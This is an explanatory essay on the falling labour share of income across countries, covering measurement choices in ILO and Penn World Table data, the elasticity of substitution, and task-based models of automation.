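# Robots, automation and the labour share of income: evidence from country-year panels

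## The labour share and the question about machines

The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as land, buildings, machines and patents, and some goes to governments through taxes on production. Economists track the labour share partly because it bears on inequality, since wealthier households own most of the capital, and partly because it affects the formulas they use to describe economic growth. An old worry is that machines reduce the labour share. If a firm buys equipment that does what its employees used to do, some of the income that went to them may go to the equipment's owners instead. Countries have adopted robots and other capital at very different speeds, so researchers can examine whether the labour share fell further in countries that adopted more.

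Suppose a country produces goods and services worth 100 units in a year, and 60 of them go to workers as wages, benefits and employers' contributions to social insurance. The labour share is 60%. Twenty years later the country produces 200 units and workers receive 112, so the share has fallen by 4 percentage points to 56%. Workers' income has risen by 87%, but output has risen by 100%. A falling labour share means that pay has grown more slowly than total income, which can happen whether pay rises, stagnates or falls.

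The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that compiles labour statistics, publishes a labour share series for most countries. The measure, *Indicator 10.4.1*, is the total compensation of employees plus an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working, divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Self-employed workers' labour income has to be estimated because a shopkeeper's takings, for example, pay for both the hours behind the counter and the shop, and no statistical office observes the two parts separately. Leaving it out would make workers' share look too small, especially in poorer countries, where self-employment is more common.

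### A ratio that economists took to be constant

David Ricardo argued in 1817 that the division of income between labour and capital was the principal problem of political economy. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists were struck by how little this division changed. In *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output*, Keynes (1939) remarked that labour's share had stayed nearly the same in Britain and the United States since the 1910s, and called this "a bit of a miracle". In 1957, Nicholas Kaldor included the stability of the share among the broad facts that a theory of economic growth should explain.

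The constancy of the labour share looked like a miracle because so much else had changed. Over the same decades firms had replaced their techniques, and capital per worker and real income per head had grown enormously. One would expect changes that large to favour either labour or capital. The constancy was also convenient, because it allowed economists to describe a whole economy with a formula in which the shares of labour and capital never change. *The Great Ratios in economics* (Smith, 2019) recounts how the labour share became one of several such stable quantities, which the economists Klein and Kosobud called the "Great Ratios".

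Robert Solow, the best-known sceptic, wrote in 1958 that the constancy of the labour share "may be an optical illusion" and warned against treating the share as a constant of nature. Such an illusion could arise because a national share is an average over many industries, and rises in some will offset falls in others without any economic law at work. "Roughly constant" also has no clear meaning until someone specifies how much movement would count as a lot.

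Later data partly support both sides. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, reconstructed the US share from 1929 to 2022 under several definitions. On one of the two he prefers, it fell by only 0.2 percentage points per decade between 1946 and 1970, so economists of Kaldor's generation were observing a nearly constant share. It then fell by 1.6 points per decade up to 1995 and by 1.8 points per decade after that. From 1929 to 1945, the share rose by 3.0 points per decade under one assumption about the income of the self-employed and fell by 3.9 under another. The data for those years are too sensitive to accounting choices to support a law, whatever figures Keynes was using.

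Krämer (2010), in *The alleged stability of the labour share of income*, pointed out that the labour share had been trending downwards in almost all developed economies for thirty years, while many economists still believed it was constant in the long run.

### How far the share has fallen

Karabarbounis estimates that the global labour share has fallen by roughly 6 percentage points since 1980, using data up to 2019 from 27 countries that together produce about half of world GDP. The fall is 5.9 points when countries are weighted by GDP, and 6.7 points in the median country. His measure covers the whole economy and assumes that the self-employed split their income between work and capital in the same proportions as everyone else. The share fell in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, including countries as different as the United States, Germany, Japan, China, India and Mexico. It rose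 in Brazil, Britain and Russia.

The size of the fall in the labour share depends on the starting year and on which countries have data from that year. Karabarbounis has data from 1995 for 57 countries with 85% of world GDP, and their weighted average labour share fell by 2.6 percentage points between 1995 and 2019. The share did not fall in at least a quarter of these countries.

The ILO's figures are lower and decline more slowly. Its *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) estimates that the global share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, with nearly 40% of the fall in the three pandemic years 2020 to 2022. The next year's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) puts the share at 53.0% in 2014 and 52.4% in 2024. The ILO estimates that without this fall the average worker would have earned about $290 more in 2024, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.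 The most recent global figures, in the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*, are 53.0% for 2015 and 52.6% for 2025.

These estimates imply that the labour share has fallen by about 1.5 percentage points per decade since 1980 (27 countries), 1.1 since 1995 (57 countries), 0.8 since 2004 and 0.4 since 2015 (the ILO's near-global coverage). The decline may be tapering off, but these figures are weak evidence for that because the countries covered and the definition change between estimates. The dates within the ILO series are also uncertain. In 2024 the ILO described the share as flat after 2022, whereas the United Nations now places the steepest fall in 2023, when inflation had outpaced wages. The ILO fills gaps in the country data with statistical estimates and updates them, so its dates can shift in this way.

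The US labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the same series back to a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960. Despite that title, the series covers only the non-farm business sector, which is about three-quarters of GDP and excludes government and owner-occupied housing. It also assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees. Karabarbounis built a whole-economy series on the same wage assumption, and it fell 9.3 points between 1946 and 2022, the most of all his measures. The fall was 6.5 points when he assumed equal shares instead. The best-known US number therefore comes from a method that tends to produce a large decline. All six of his measures fell, so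 the direction is not in doubt.

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives an even lower US figure. It cites Commerce Department data that put workers' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, the income-side counterpart of GDP. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers. This ratio covers the whole economy, including government, and counts none of the income of the self-employed as labour income. It is therefore lower than the other figure, and the gap between them reflects only the difference in definition.

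Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks artificial intelligence is mostly not responsible for the record low in the US labour share. In an interview with Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, he attributed the productivity gains behind the low to a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending, and said that they largely predate the AI boom. The timing fits at least partly, because the US share had already spent most of the years since 2010 between 54% and 57%. But this is one analyst's reading of one country, and it doesn't separate the contribution of machines from that of firms that simply hired fewer people. Daco also expects new technology to concentrate gains in a few large companies, which is another mechanism.

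### Why compare countries, and why it is hard

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do. Capital deepening is a rise in capital per worker or per unit of output. A car plant that replaces its welders with robots does both, while a builder who gives each bricklayer better scaffolding only deepens capital. The two may affect the labour share differently, and whether capital deepening raises or lowers it depends on how easily capital can substitute for labour.

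Economists study the labour share and automation across countries with a country-year panel, which has one observation for each country in each year, such as Germany in 2004 or Germany in 2005. The ILO series behind Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* is an example. It covers some 188 countries and territories from 2004 to 2025, so it could hold about 4,000 observations.

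Country-year panels are appealing because people care about labour's share of national income. Suppose robots cut the labour share in car factories but also make cars cheaper, so households have more to spend on restaurants and childcare, where most of the income goes to staff. A study of car factories would find a fall in the labour share. The national share might fall less, or not at all, and only national data would show this.

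Karabarbounis gives another reason to compare countries. Countries as different as India and the United States, or Korea and France, are unlikely to have seen similar declines in the labour share for unrelated reasons, so he infers a common cause. The inference is reasonable but hard to test with a country panel, which estimates effects from differences between countries. If cheaper computers lowered the labour share by the same amount everywhere, a panel would show no effect, even if computers had caused the entire decline. It can detect only the effect of adopting more machines than other countries did.

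The panels also cover few countries. Karabarbounis has data for 16 countries back to 1970, 27 back to 1980 and 57 back to 1995. Extra years help only to a limited extent, because a country's labour share in one year is a good guide to its share in the next. Some observations are also estimates, because the ILO predicts a country's labour share from other labour-market and economic indicators when the country reports no usable data. A researcher who relates these estimates to GDP may partly recover the ILO's own prediction formula.

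Movements in the labour share are also small relative to the noise. In a recession, profits often fall faster than pay, which raises the labour share for a year or two even if technology has not changed. A pandemic can move the share as much in three years as it would otherwise move in a decade. Causation can also run from the labour share to automation, because firms have more reason to buy machines where labour is expensive and takes a large part of income.

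Above all, robots spread at the same time as other changes that could lower the labour share. Firms in rich countries moved labour-intensive production abroad and imported more. In some markets, a few firms may have gained the power to charge well above cost, and the extra goes to profit. Unions lost members and bargaining strength in many places. Part of the fall may also be an artefact of how statisticians classify housing, software or the income of the self-employed, though Karabarbounis doubts that most countries would have seen the same distortion.

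He thinks technology is the most plausible root cause, though he grants that this is not necessarily the dominant view among economists. He also thinks the causes are intertwined, with automation working partly through the structure of product markets. This makes it hard to rule out rival explanations one at a time. If automation helps large firms grow larger, a study that holds market power constant to isolate the effect of machines will also remove part of that effect.

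## How the labour share is measured, at current and constant prices

Let w be average pay per hour, including benefits, and L the number of hours people work. Let Y be the quantity of goods and services a country produces, and P the GDP deflator, which is the price index for that output. Total pay is then wL, GDP in money is PY, and

labour share = wL / PY = (w/P) / (Y/L)

On the right-hand side, w/P is pay in units of output, and Y/L is output per hour, or labour productivity. A falling labour share therefore means that pay in units of output has grown more slowly than productivity, as Dao, Das and colleagues (2017) note in *Why Is Labor Receiving a Smaller Share of Global Income?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper.

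Total pay and GDP are both measured in the same year's money, so inflation cannot distort their ratio, and deflating both by the same index leaves the labour share unchanged. The Penn World Table, a database of output, capital and productivity that economists at Groningen and Davis maintain, therefore has a labour share series only at current prices. FRED, the US Federal Reserve's data service, reproduces the series country by country as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026).

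The labour share at constant prices can differ from the share at current prices only if pay and output have different deflators, usually consumer prices for pay and the GDP deflator for output. If pay rises from 60 to 69 and GDP from 100 to 121, while consumer prices rise by 15% and the GDP deflator by 10%, the labour share falls from 60% to 57.0% at current prices and to 54.5% at constant prices.

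| | Pay | GDP | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |
| End, current prices | 69 | 121 | 57.0% |
| End, GDP deflator on both | 62.7 | 110 | 57.0% |
| End, consumer prices on pay, GDP deflator on output | 60 | 110 | 54.5% |

The labour share fell by 3 percentage points. The last row shows a fall of 5.5 points, but the extra 2.5 points come only from a change in consumer prices relative to the prices of what the country produces. They do not represent income that shifted from workers to anyone else.

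Deflating labour compensation by consumer prices and output by the GDP deflator biases a study of automation. The GDP deflator includes the prices of the machines a country makes, but consumer prices do not. When those machines get cheaper, the deflator therefore rises more slowly than consumer prices, and the measured labour share falls even if the share at current prices is unchanged. A regression would then find that the labour share falls where capital goods get cheaper, which is the effect researchers are looking for, even though the mismatched deflators created it.

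### Two kinds of real wage

The product wage is pay divided by the GDP deflator, and the consumption wage is pay divided by consumer prices. If hours did not change in the example above, productivity rose by 10% and the product wage by 4.5%, while the consumption wage stayed the same.

The product wage and the consumption wage serve different purposes. Dao and colleagues explain that the product wage affects firms' hiring decisions because it is the cost of a worker relative to the price of what the firm sells. It is also the right wage to compare with productivity when studying how income is divided. The consumption wage measures what workers can buy. If the price of imported oil jumps, consumer prices rise relative to the prices of domestic output, and the consumption wage falls behind productivity even if labour's share of income has not changed.

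In *Pay and Productivity in Canada*, Williams writes growth in the consumption wage as roughly the sum of growth in productivity, the labour share and "labour's terms of trade", which is the price of output relative to the price of consumption. In the example, productivity rose by 10%, the labour share fell by 5% (not percentage points) and labour's terms of trade fell by about 4%, so the consumption wage was unchanged.

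A Canadian study by Sharpe and colleagues, summarised by Williams, found that median hourly earnings, deflated by consumer prices, lagged productivity by 1.26% a year between 1980 and 2005. About half of the gap came from an incomplete measure of pay and from average earnings pulling away from the median. Almost two-thirds of the rest came from labour's terms of trade, leaving only about a sixth of the total gap for the labour share itself. Across rich countries, the OECD's *Labour income and productivity* reports that using consumer prices widens the gap between pay and productivity in half of the countries with data. So a chart of stagnating real wages beside rising productivity is weak evidence about the labour share unless both lines use the same price index.

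### Where constant prices belong

Constant prices are essential for the other variables in a country panel. GDP per capita at current prices rises with inflation, so a researcher who wants to know whether a country became richer has to remove price changes. The term "constant prices" is a little misleading because, as the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *User Guide to PWT 10.0 data files* points out, most statistical offices now chain together year-to-year changes, so the result is no longer in the prices of any one year. "Real GDP" or "the volume of GDP" would be more exact.

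The Penn tables use "current" in a second sense. Their GDP "at current PPPs" (purchasing power parities, the exchange rates that equalise price levels between countries) values every country's output at a common set of prices within a given year, so it suits comparisons between countries in that year. For studies that compare growth across countries, Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer (2025), in *Penn World Table version 11.0*, recommend a different series, which uses growth rates from the national accounts. A panel with country fixed effects, which remove whatever is constant in a country, relies on changes within each country, so this second series is the natural choice for its GDP control. That control is also closely related to Y/L in the identity, so holding it constant holds part of the labour share's own formula constant.

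The capital stock also needs constant prices, because a lathe bought in 1995 and one bought in 2015 cannot be added together at their purchase prices. The Penn method, which Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer described in *The Next Generation of the Penn World Table* (2015), starts from an initial stock, subtracts a year's depreciation, adds that year's investment at constant prices, and repeats. The method tracks each type of asset, such as buildings, vehicles and computers, separately and with its own depreciation rate. Multiplying each stock by the asset's current price gives its value at current prices.

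The capital-output ratio, which theory connects to the labour share, can therefore move differently at constant and current prices. Suppose a country starts with capital of 250 and GDP of 100, then doubles its capital and produces 60% more output. The price of capital goods stays the same, while the GDP deflator rises by 25%. At constant prices, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.1 (500/160) because the country has more capital per unit of output. At current prices, it stays at 2.5 (500/200) because the rise in output prices offsets that increase.

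Both numbers are valid, but a paper that reports "capital deepening" should specify which one it uses. When capital goods become relatively cheaper, the ratio rises faster at constant prices than at current prices, and the difference is largest for computers and other equipment. It is smaller for the whole capital stock, because buildings make up on average 80% of its value. Since version 9.1, the Penn tables have also included a measure of capital services, which gives short-lived assets such as software more weight than their market value would. This measure is probably more suitable for a study of automation, since long-lived assets such as warehouses do not replace workers.

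### The income of the self-employed

National accounts combine the labour and capital income of unincorporated businesses in one item, mixed income. Douglas Gollin's 2002 paper *Getting Income Shares Right* set out the standard ways to split it. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer applied these methods to 2005 data for as many countries as they could and added a method based on agriculture.

| Method | What counts as labour income | Average share, 2005 | Countries |
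|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Employees' compensation only | 42% | 103 |
| All mixed income | Compensation plus all mixed income | 60% | 53 |
| Same share | Mixed income splits as the rest of the economy does | 53% | 53 |
| Same wage | The self-employed earn employees' average pay | 67% | 89 |
| Agriculture | Compensation plus all value added in farming | 51% | 103 |

The samples differ, so the averages are only roughly comparable, but the choice of method can clearly move the measured labour share by more than ten percentage points. The same-wage method is badly inaccurate in poor countries. In advanced economies employees are 85% to 95% of all workers, so scaling up their pay to cover everyone changes little. In many emerging economies they are less than half, and the method then more than doubles the unadjusted share. It gave Indonesia a labour share of 92%, against 44% with the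 agriculture method. For Bhutan and Lesotho it gave more than 200%, probably because their statisticians had already included the self-employed in employees' pay.

Making no adjustment is worse for a panel, because people move from self-employment to paid jobs as countries grow. Imagine a GDP of 100 and 100 workers, 50 of whom are employees earning 30 in total. If 25 of the self-employed take jobs at the same average pay and GDP stays at 100, compensation rises to 45 and the unadjusted share jumps from 30% to 45%, even if nobody earns more. Feenstra and colleagues found that the unadjusted share is strongly related to GDP per capita across countries, and that the relationship disappears after adjustment.

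The remaining argument is mostly between the same-wage and same-share methods. Karabarbounis prefers the same-share method because he doubts that production technology changes when a business changes legally from a proprietorship to a company. He also notes that many people value self-employment for reasons other than money, so they would be better off than employees if they also earned employees' wages. In his example, an Uber driver earns income partly from driving and partly from owning the car. The same-wage method values the driver's hours at the hourly pay of employed drivers, while the same-share method counts the same fraction of the driver's income as labour income as in driving companies.

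Fixed effects absorb constant differences in the level of the labour share, so the method used to estimate the labour income of the self-employed matters only if it affects changes in the share. *Accounting for the Self-Employed in Labour Share Estimates*, an OECD study of the United States, matched the self-employed to employees in the same industry with the same education. This raised the labour share by 2.5 percentage points but did not change its path between 2003 and 2009, though six years is a short period. Over 1946–2022, the same-wage method gives a US decline almost 3 points larger than the same-share method does, so the choice of method matters in a long panel.

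### Depreciation and investment in software

Gross income includes the part of a country's yearly output that only replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment and buildings, and net income excludes it. In 2019, according to the accounts Karabarbounis reproduces, American employees received $11.4 trillion, which was 52.6% of gross national income and 62.6% of net national income.

The gross and net labour shares can differ in trend as well as level. Suppose output is 100 in both years, depreciation rises from 15 to 20 and pay falls from 60 to 57. The gross share falls by 3 points, while the net share rises slightly, from 70.6% to 71.3%. Owners' net income falls from 25 to 23. Workers and owners both receive less because more of the output goes into replacing equipment.

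This case matters for automation because computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly. As firms shift towards them, depreciation takes up more of output and the gross labour share tends to fall mechanically. Depreciation rates are also higher in richer countries. Feenstra and colleagues put the 2011 rate at 4.1% of the capital stock in the US and 3.1% in China. So part of the fall that a panel study attributes to automation may be real but reflect higher depreciation, with no extra income for the owners of the machines.

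The economist Matthew Rognlie argues for a net labour share, which leaves depreciation out of the denominator, and Williams follows him in the Canadian study. Karabarbounis defends the gross share, which includes depreciation, because depreciation absorbs resources and so belongs in the total for questions about production. He adds that statistical offices impute depreciation, which introduces error into any net figure, and that net income in a single year is a poor guide to how well off capital owners are, since that depends on what they can consume over time. The gross share is the better measure for studying whether machines replace workers in production, but a claim that the owners of machines gained what workers lost would need the net share.

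The labour share also depends on how statisticians classify firms' spending on software and research. They used to treat much of it as a running cost and now count it as investment. If a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 10 on software and 60 on staff, counting the software as a cost gives value added of 90 and a labour share of 66.7%. Counting it as investment gives value added of 100 and a share of 60%. As this spending grows, the labour share falls further under the new convention than under the old one. Williams cites Koh and colleagues, who in 2020 questioned on these grounds whether the US labour share had really declined.

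Karabarbounis accepts the new convention because such spending produces future returns for the owners. In his example, an economy produces 100, pays workers 60 and invests 20, so the labour share is 60%, or 75% if investment is excluded from income. If companies then invested 10 and paid out the other 10 as dividends, the second figure would fall to 67%, although production had not changed. This is a good reason not to exclude all investment, but it is a weaker objection to Koh and colleagues' point that a change in accounting practice can look like a change in technology.

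### Housing, government and the corporate sector

National accounts count rent as output, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Hardly any of this rent is pay for work. In the United States, real estate made up 12.5% of value added between 1987 and 2021, and its labour share was about 8%. If rents rise faster than other prices, the national labour share can fall even if nothing changes in any workplace. With a labour share of 5% in housing and 65% everywhere else, an increase in housing from 10% to 13% of GDP lowers the national labour share by 1.8 percentage points.

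Government poses the opposite problem, because public services have no market price and statisticians value them at cost, as pay plus depreciation, with no net profit. This makes the labour share of government high and, as the OECD notes, artificially limits how much it can vary. One way to avoid both problems is to look only at companies, which exclude government and, in the American accounts, owner-occupied housing and unincorporated self-employment. However, companies produce only 50% to 60% of US GDP.

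Karabarbounis calculated how much each choice changes the US decline. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Measure | 1946–2022, total | 1971–1995, per decade | 1996–2022, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, same share | −6.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, same wage | −9.3 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Same share, without housing | −4.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Same share, without government | −8.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
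| Same share, with a return on government assets | −5.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Companies only | −7.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

Leaving out housing removes about a third of the decline in the American labour share since 1946, but none of the decline since 1996. The timing for companies is very different from that for the whole economy, with almost no trend between 1971 and 1995 and then a steep fall. Two researchers who apply the same theory to the same country could therefore disagree about when the labour share began to fall because they measure it differently.

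Outside the United States the adjustments seem to matter more. The OECD also leaves out farming and mining, because a jump in commodity prices raises profits without raising pay to match. Leaving out these industries, real estate and the non-market sector (mainly public administration, health and education) shrinks the average decline since the mid-1990s, but it shrinks the decline in only about half of individual countries. According to Williams, *Revisiting the global decline of the (non-housing) labor share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) treats self-employment and housing the same way in every country and finds a decline in the corporate labour share only in American manufacturing. The share was stable in the rest of the US economy and in the countries of the European Union.

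This result is hard to reconcile with the global decline of about 6 points that Karabarbounis reports, but his estimate covers whole economies, including housing. He doubts that most countries would share the same distortion, but this objection is weaker for housing, because house prices and rents rose in many rich countries over the same period. If Gutiérrez and Piton are right, a European panel has little average decline for automation to explain. The panel could still detect an effect of robots, because countries differ around a flat average, but researchers could not multiply that effect by the growth in robots to explain an average decline that did not happen.

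The choice between domestic and national income matters less in most countries. Domestic income is what people and capital in a country produce, and national income is what its residents earn, including from abroad. In the United States the ratio of the two is stable and close to one. Ireland is the well-known exception, because foreign multinationals book large profits there, which inflates GDP and lowers the labour share because of tax rather than technology. Studies of machines and production need the domestic measure, so they have to treat Ireland separately or leave it out.

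### The ILO and Penn World Table series

Most country panels use labour share data from the ILO, the Penn World Table or the OECD. The ILO and Penn series differ in four ways that matter for a panel.

The ILO divides labour income by GDP, which includes taxes on products such as value-added tax. The Penn tables divide it by GDP at basic prices, which leaves those taxes out because they are income for neither workers nor owners. If labour income is 54% of GDP and taxes on products are 10%, the labour share is 54% by the ILO's method and 60% by the Penn method. A rise in value-added tax would lower the ILO's figure even if the split between workers and owners stayed the same.

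They also treat the self-employed differently. *Assessing inequality using labour income* (2020), an ILO chapter, uses household surveys from 95 countries to estimate what the self-employed earn by working. Feenstra and colleagues relied on national accounts and chose a method for each country. They used the same-share method where data on mixed income existed. Elsewhere they took the smaller of the same-wage and agriculture estimates, unless the unadjusted share was above 70%. For 2005, they used the same-share method for 60 countries, the agriculture method for 62, the same-wage method for four and no adjustment for one.

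The agriculture method is a reasonable guess for a single year, because farming employs about half of the self-employed in poorer countries and uses little equipment. But the method makes the measured labour share depend on the size of farming. If farming shrinks from 30% to 15% of GDP as farmers move to town to drive taxis and run market stalls, the measured share falls by 15 points unless employees' pay grows to fill the gap, because the method counts none of the drivers' and stallholders' income. Countries that industrialise also acquire machines, so panel estimates could wrongly include this fall in the effect of capital. The ILO's surveys cover the self-employed outside farming, so its series is safer for poorer countries.

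The ILO's modelled series begins only in 2004, so any study of robots in the 1990s has to use the Penn or OECD figures. Version 11.0 of the Penn World Table, released in October 2025, runs from 1950 to 2023. It covers 185 countries, but the Quality of Government Institute's catalogue entry, *Share of labour compensation in GDP at current national prices*, lists only 133 with a labour share. Updating an older panel to this version is also likely to change other variables slightly. For example, Chinese GDP now follows the official figures rather than an adjusted series, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025).

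The two databases fill gaps in different ways. The ILO predicts missing shares and also projects the latest years. The ILO's *WESO September 2024 Update* (2024) uses wage data, the IMF's figures for GDP and inflation, and the OECD's quarterly labour shares, which leave out the self-employed. It shows the share in Europe and Central Asia 1.8 points below its 2019 level in 2022 and a projected 1.0 point below it in 2024.

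*Extending WID National Accounts Series* (Dietrich et al., 2025) provides gross and net labour shares for 216 countries from 1980 to 2023, with mixed income as a separate item.

### Years without data

The Penn labour share for Britain is exactly 0.6186 in every year from 1950 to 1970. It changes to 0.6062 in 1971 and varies every year after that. The Dutch series repeats 0.694 from 1950 and the Chinese series repeats 0.592 from 1952, but the American series varies from the start.

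The Penn World Table economists fill gaps in the labour share data so that users get a complete table. Where a country has no data for its early years, they copy the first observed value backwards. Where the latest years are missing, they copy the last value forwards, and between two observations they draw a straight line. The copied values produce flat stretches, which are not evidence for the old idea that the labour share is constant. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's guide describes a variable, i_labsh2, that marks whether each year's figure comes from data, a copied value or a straight line.

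The copied values are common. When Feenstra and colleagues ran regressions on observed values alone, they had 2,237 observations for up to 127 countries, or fewer than 18 years per country on average, in a table that then covered 62 years. They note that far fewer observed values date from before the 1990s.

In a country panel, copied values of the labour share usually pull the estimated effect of capital towards zero. Britain's capital stock and income grew a great deal between 1950 and 1970, but the copied labour share did not change. A regression with fixed effects therefore averages 20 years of new machines and an unchanged labour share with the years that contain information. Copied years also inflate the sample size, so the estimate can appear more precise than it is.

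Linear interpolation between observations spreads one change evenly over many years, so yearly regressions relate the labour share to events that had nothing to do with its movement. A long difference, the change over a decade or more, avoids this if the years at both ends are real observations. If the value at one end is copied from another year, the measured change is too small, and if both ends are copies of the same value, it is zero.

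The ILO fills gaps by predicting missing shares from variables such as GDP, which can create a relationship where none exists, while copying tends to hide real relationships. Panel results are therefore more convincing if they are similar with both databases.

The obvious remedy is to drop every flagged year, as Feenstra and colleagues did in their own regressions. They still found that the measured labour share declined over time. However, dropping these years leaves a sample with few early years and few poor countries, because that is where the data are missing.

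## How capital deepening and automation change the labour share

Capital deepening and automation are easy to confuse in the data, because national accounts record both as investment and both raise capital per worker. Capital deepening can raise or lower the labour share, depending on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Automation lowers the labour share of the firms that adopt it, whatever that elasticity is.

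### More capital with the same technology

A production function is a formula for the output that a country can produce with given amounts of capital and labour. The constant-elasticity form is

Y = [a K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) (E L)^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here Y is the quantity of output, K the quantity of capital, L hours worked and E the productivity of each hour. The weight a sets the importance of capital, and s is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms raise capital per hour by about 6% when s is 0.6 and by about 13% when s is 1.25.

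Competing firms add capital until the last unit only just pays for itself. The yearly return on a unit of capital, r, therefore equals the extra output that the unit makes possible, which is the derivative of Y with respect to K:

r = a (Y/K)^(1/s)

Capital's share of income is rK/Y, so

capital's share = a (K/Y)^((s−1)/s)

Labour receives the rest. Since K and Y are quantities, K/Y is the capital-output ratio at constant prices. Hours and their productivity affect the shares only through this ratio.

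Cantore and Levine (2011) explain in *Getting Normalization Right* that the value of the weight a depends on the units in which a researcher measures capital and output, so a is not itself a share. This doesn't matter while the technology stays the same, because a then cancels out of any comparison between two dates.

Suppose capital's share starts at 40% and K/Y rises by 20%. The new share is 40% × 1.2^((s−1)/s).

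| Elasticity s | Change in the return on capital | Capital's share afterwards | Change in the labour share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −46% | 26.1% | +13.9 |
| 0.6 | −26% | 35.4% | +4.6 |
| 1 | −17% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | −14% | 41.5% | −1.5 |

As capital becomes more plentiful, its marginal return falls by an amount that depends on s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. When capital grows by 20% relative to labour and s is 1.25, the return to capital falls by 14% relative to wages. This is too little to cancel the rise in quantity, so capital's share of income rises. When s is 0.6, the relative return falls by 26% and capital's share falls. When s is exactly 1, the two changes cancel and the shares stay constant, as in the Cobb-Douglas production function.

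Cheaper machines affect the labour share in the same way as more capital. When the cost of capital falls, firms buy more of it, but payments to capital rise relative to payments to labour only if the quantity of capital rises more than proportionally. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, s, to be above 1.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Two explanations of the falling labour share depend on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (s) above 1. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty attributes the fall to the accumulation of capital. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who estimate s at about 1.25, attribute a large part of it to cheaper capital goods. If s is below 1, both accumulation and cheaper capital goods raise the labour share.

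Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies, and 21% of them exceed 1. The average is 0.9 when each study counts equally, which looks close enough to 1 to justify the Cobb-Douglas form.

Publication bias inflates this average. An elasticity of zero or less makes little economic sense, so a researcher who obtains one will look for a better specification. A researcher who obtains 2 through an equally large error has no similar reason to doubt the result. Imprecise low estimates therefore go unreported while imprecise high ones are reported, so noisier estimates tend to be larger. Gechert and colleagues measured this relationship and calculated an average of 0.5 for estimates with no noise. Four other methods, which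 allow for more complicated patterns of selection, gave averages between 0.43 and 0.55.

The average falls further, to 0.3, if one favours comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and estimates that use the cost of capital over those that use wages alone. Using wages alone can be misleading because, if workers in one country are 10% more productive than workers elsewhere, their pay and output per hour may both be about 10% higher, whatever s is. A regression of output per hour on pay then gives an estimate of s close to 1 even if firms can hardly substitute capital for labour.

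The 95% confidence interval around 0.3 runs from about zero to 0.6. Gechert and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.5 for studies that compare countries, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81. Many of the studies use the same or similar data, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Piketty's account has a further difficulty because it requires an elasticity above 1 after subtracting depreciation, and the few estimates that subtract it are about 0.4 lower than those that don't.

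Karabarbounis calls the elasticity "one of the most controversial parameters in economics" and prefers a high value. One of the two reasons he gives is that studies with low estimates typically use wages as an explanatory variable and omit other influences that move with wages. This fits poorly with the meta-analysis, in which estimates based on wages average about 0.8 and those based on the cost of capital about 0.4.

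His other reason is stronger. In his example, one firm makes each unit of output with one worker and another uses only machines. Neither can substitute capital for labour. If the machines improve, the second firm can undercut the first, customers switch, and the industry's labour share falls as though s were above 1. The national elasticity could therefore be high even if every factory's elasticity is low. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a similar classic result from 1955, in which firms that cannot substitute at all add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1.

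The argument shows that firm and industry estimates cannot determine the national value, but not that this value exceeds 1. Gechert and colleagues found no systematic difference between whole-economy and industry estimates once they allowed for other features of the studies, and their figure for country data is still below 1. An elasticity above 1 remains possible, but most of the published evidence is against explanations that require one.

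Better data would not fully settle the disagreement, because economists cannot identify both the elasticity and changes in technology without restricting one of them. Suppose a country's K/Y rises by 20% and its labour share falls from 60% to 58.5%. These changes fit an elasticity of 1.25 with unchanged technology, but they also fit an elasticity of 0.6 if each unit of capital became 21% less productive or if capital's weight a rose by 17%. Such a large fall in productivity is hard to believe, but a rise in a is plausible because automation raises it.

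### Machines that take over tasks

The task model treats production as a list of tasks, such as cutting, welding, invoicing and delivery, and assigns each one to people or to machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it into the standard theory of automation. In the simplest case, firms spend an equal, fixed share of their costs on each task. If people do 60 of 100 tasks, they receive 60% of income. When machines take over two of those tasks, the labour share falls to 58%. The elasticity of substitution does not enter the calculation.

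Spending on a task can change when a machine makes it cheaper. If firms need every task and cannot easily substitute one for another, the automated tasks take up a smaller part of costs, and the labour share recovers slightly. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) gives a formula for this offset. If the machines do the two tasks for 30% less and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the labour share falls by about 1.8 points. The offset can never outweigh the loss of tasks, so at every value of this elasticity, automation lowers the labour share of the firms or industries that adopt it, relative to others.

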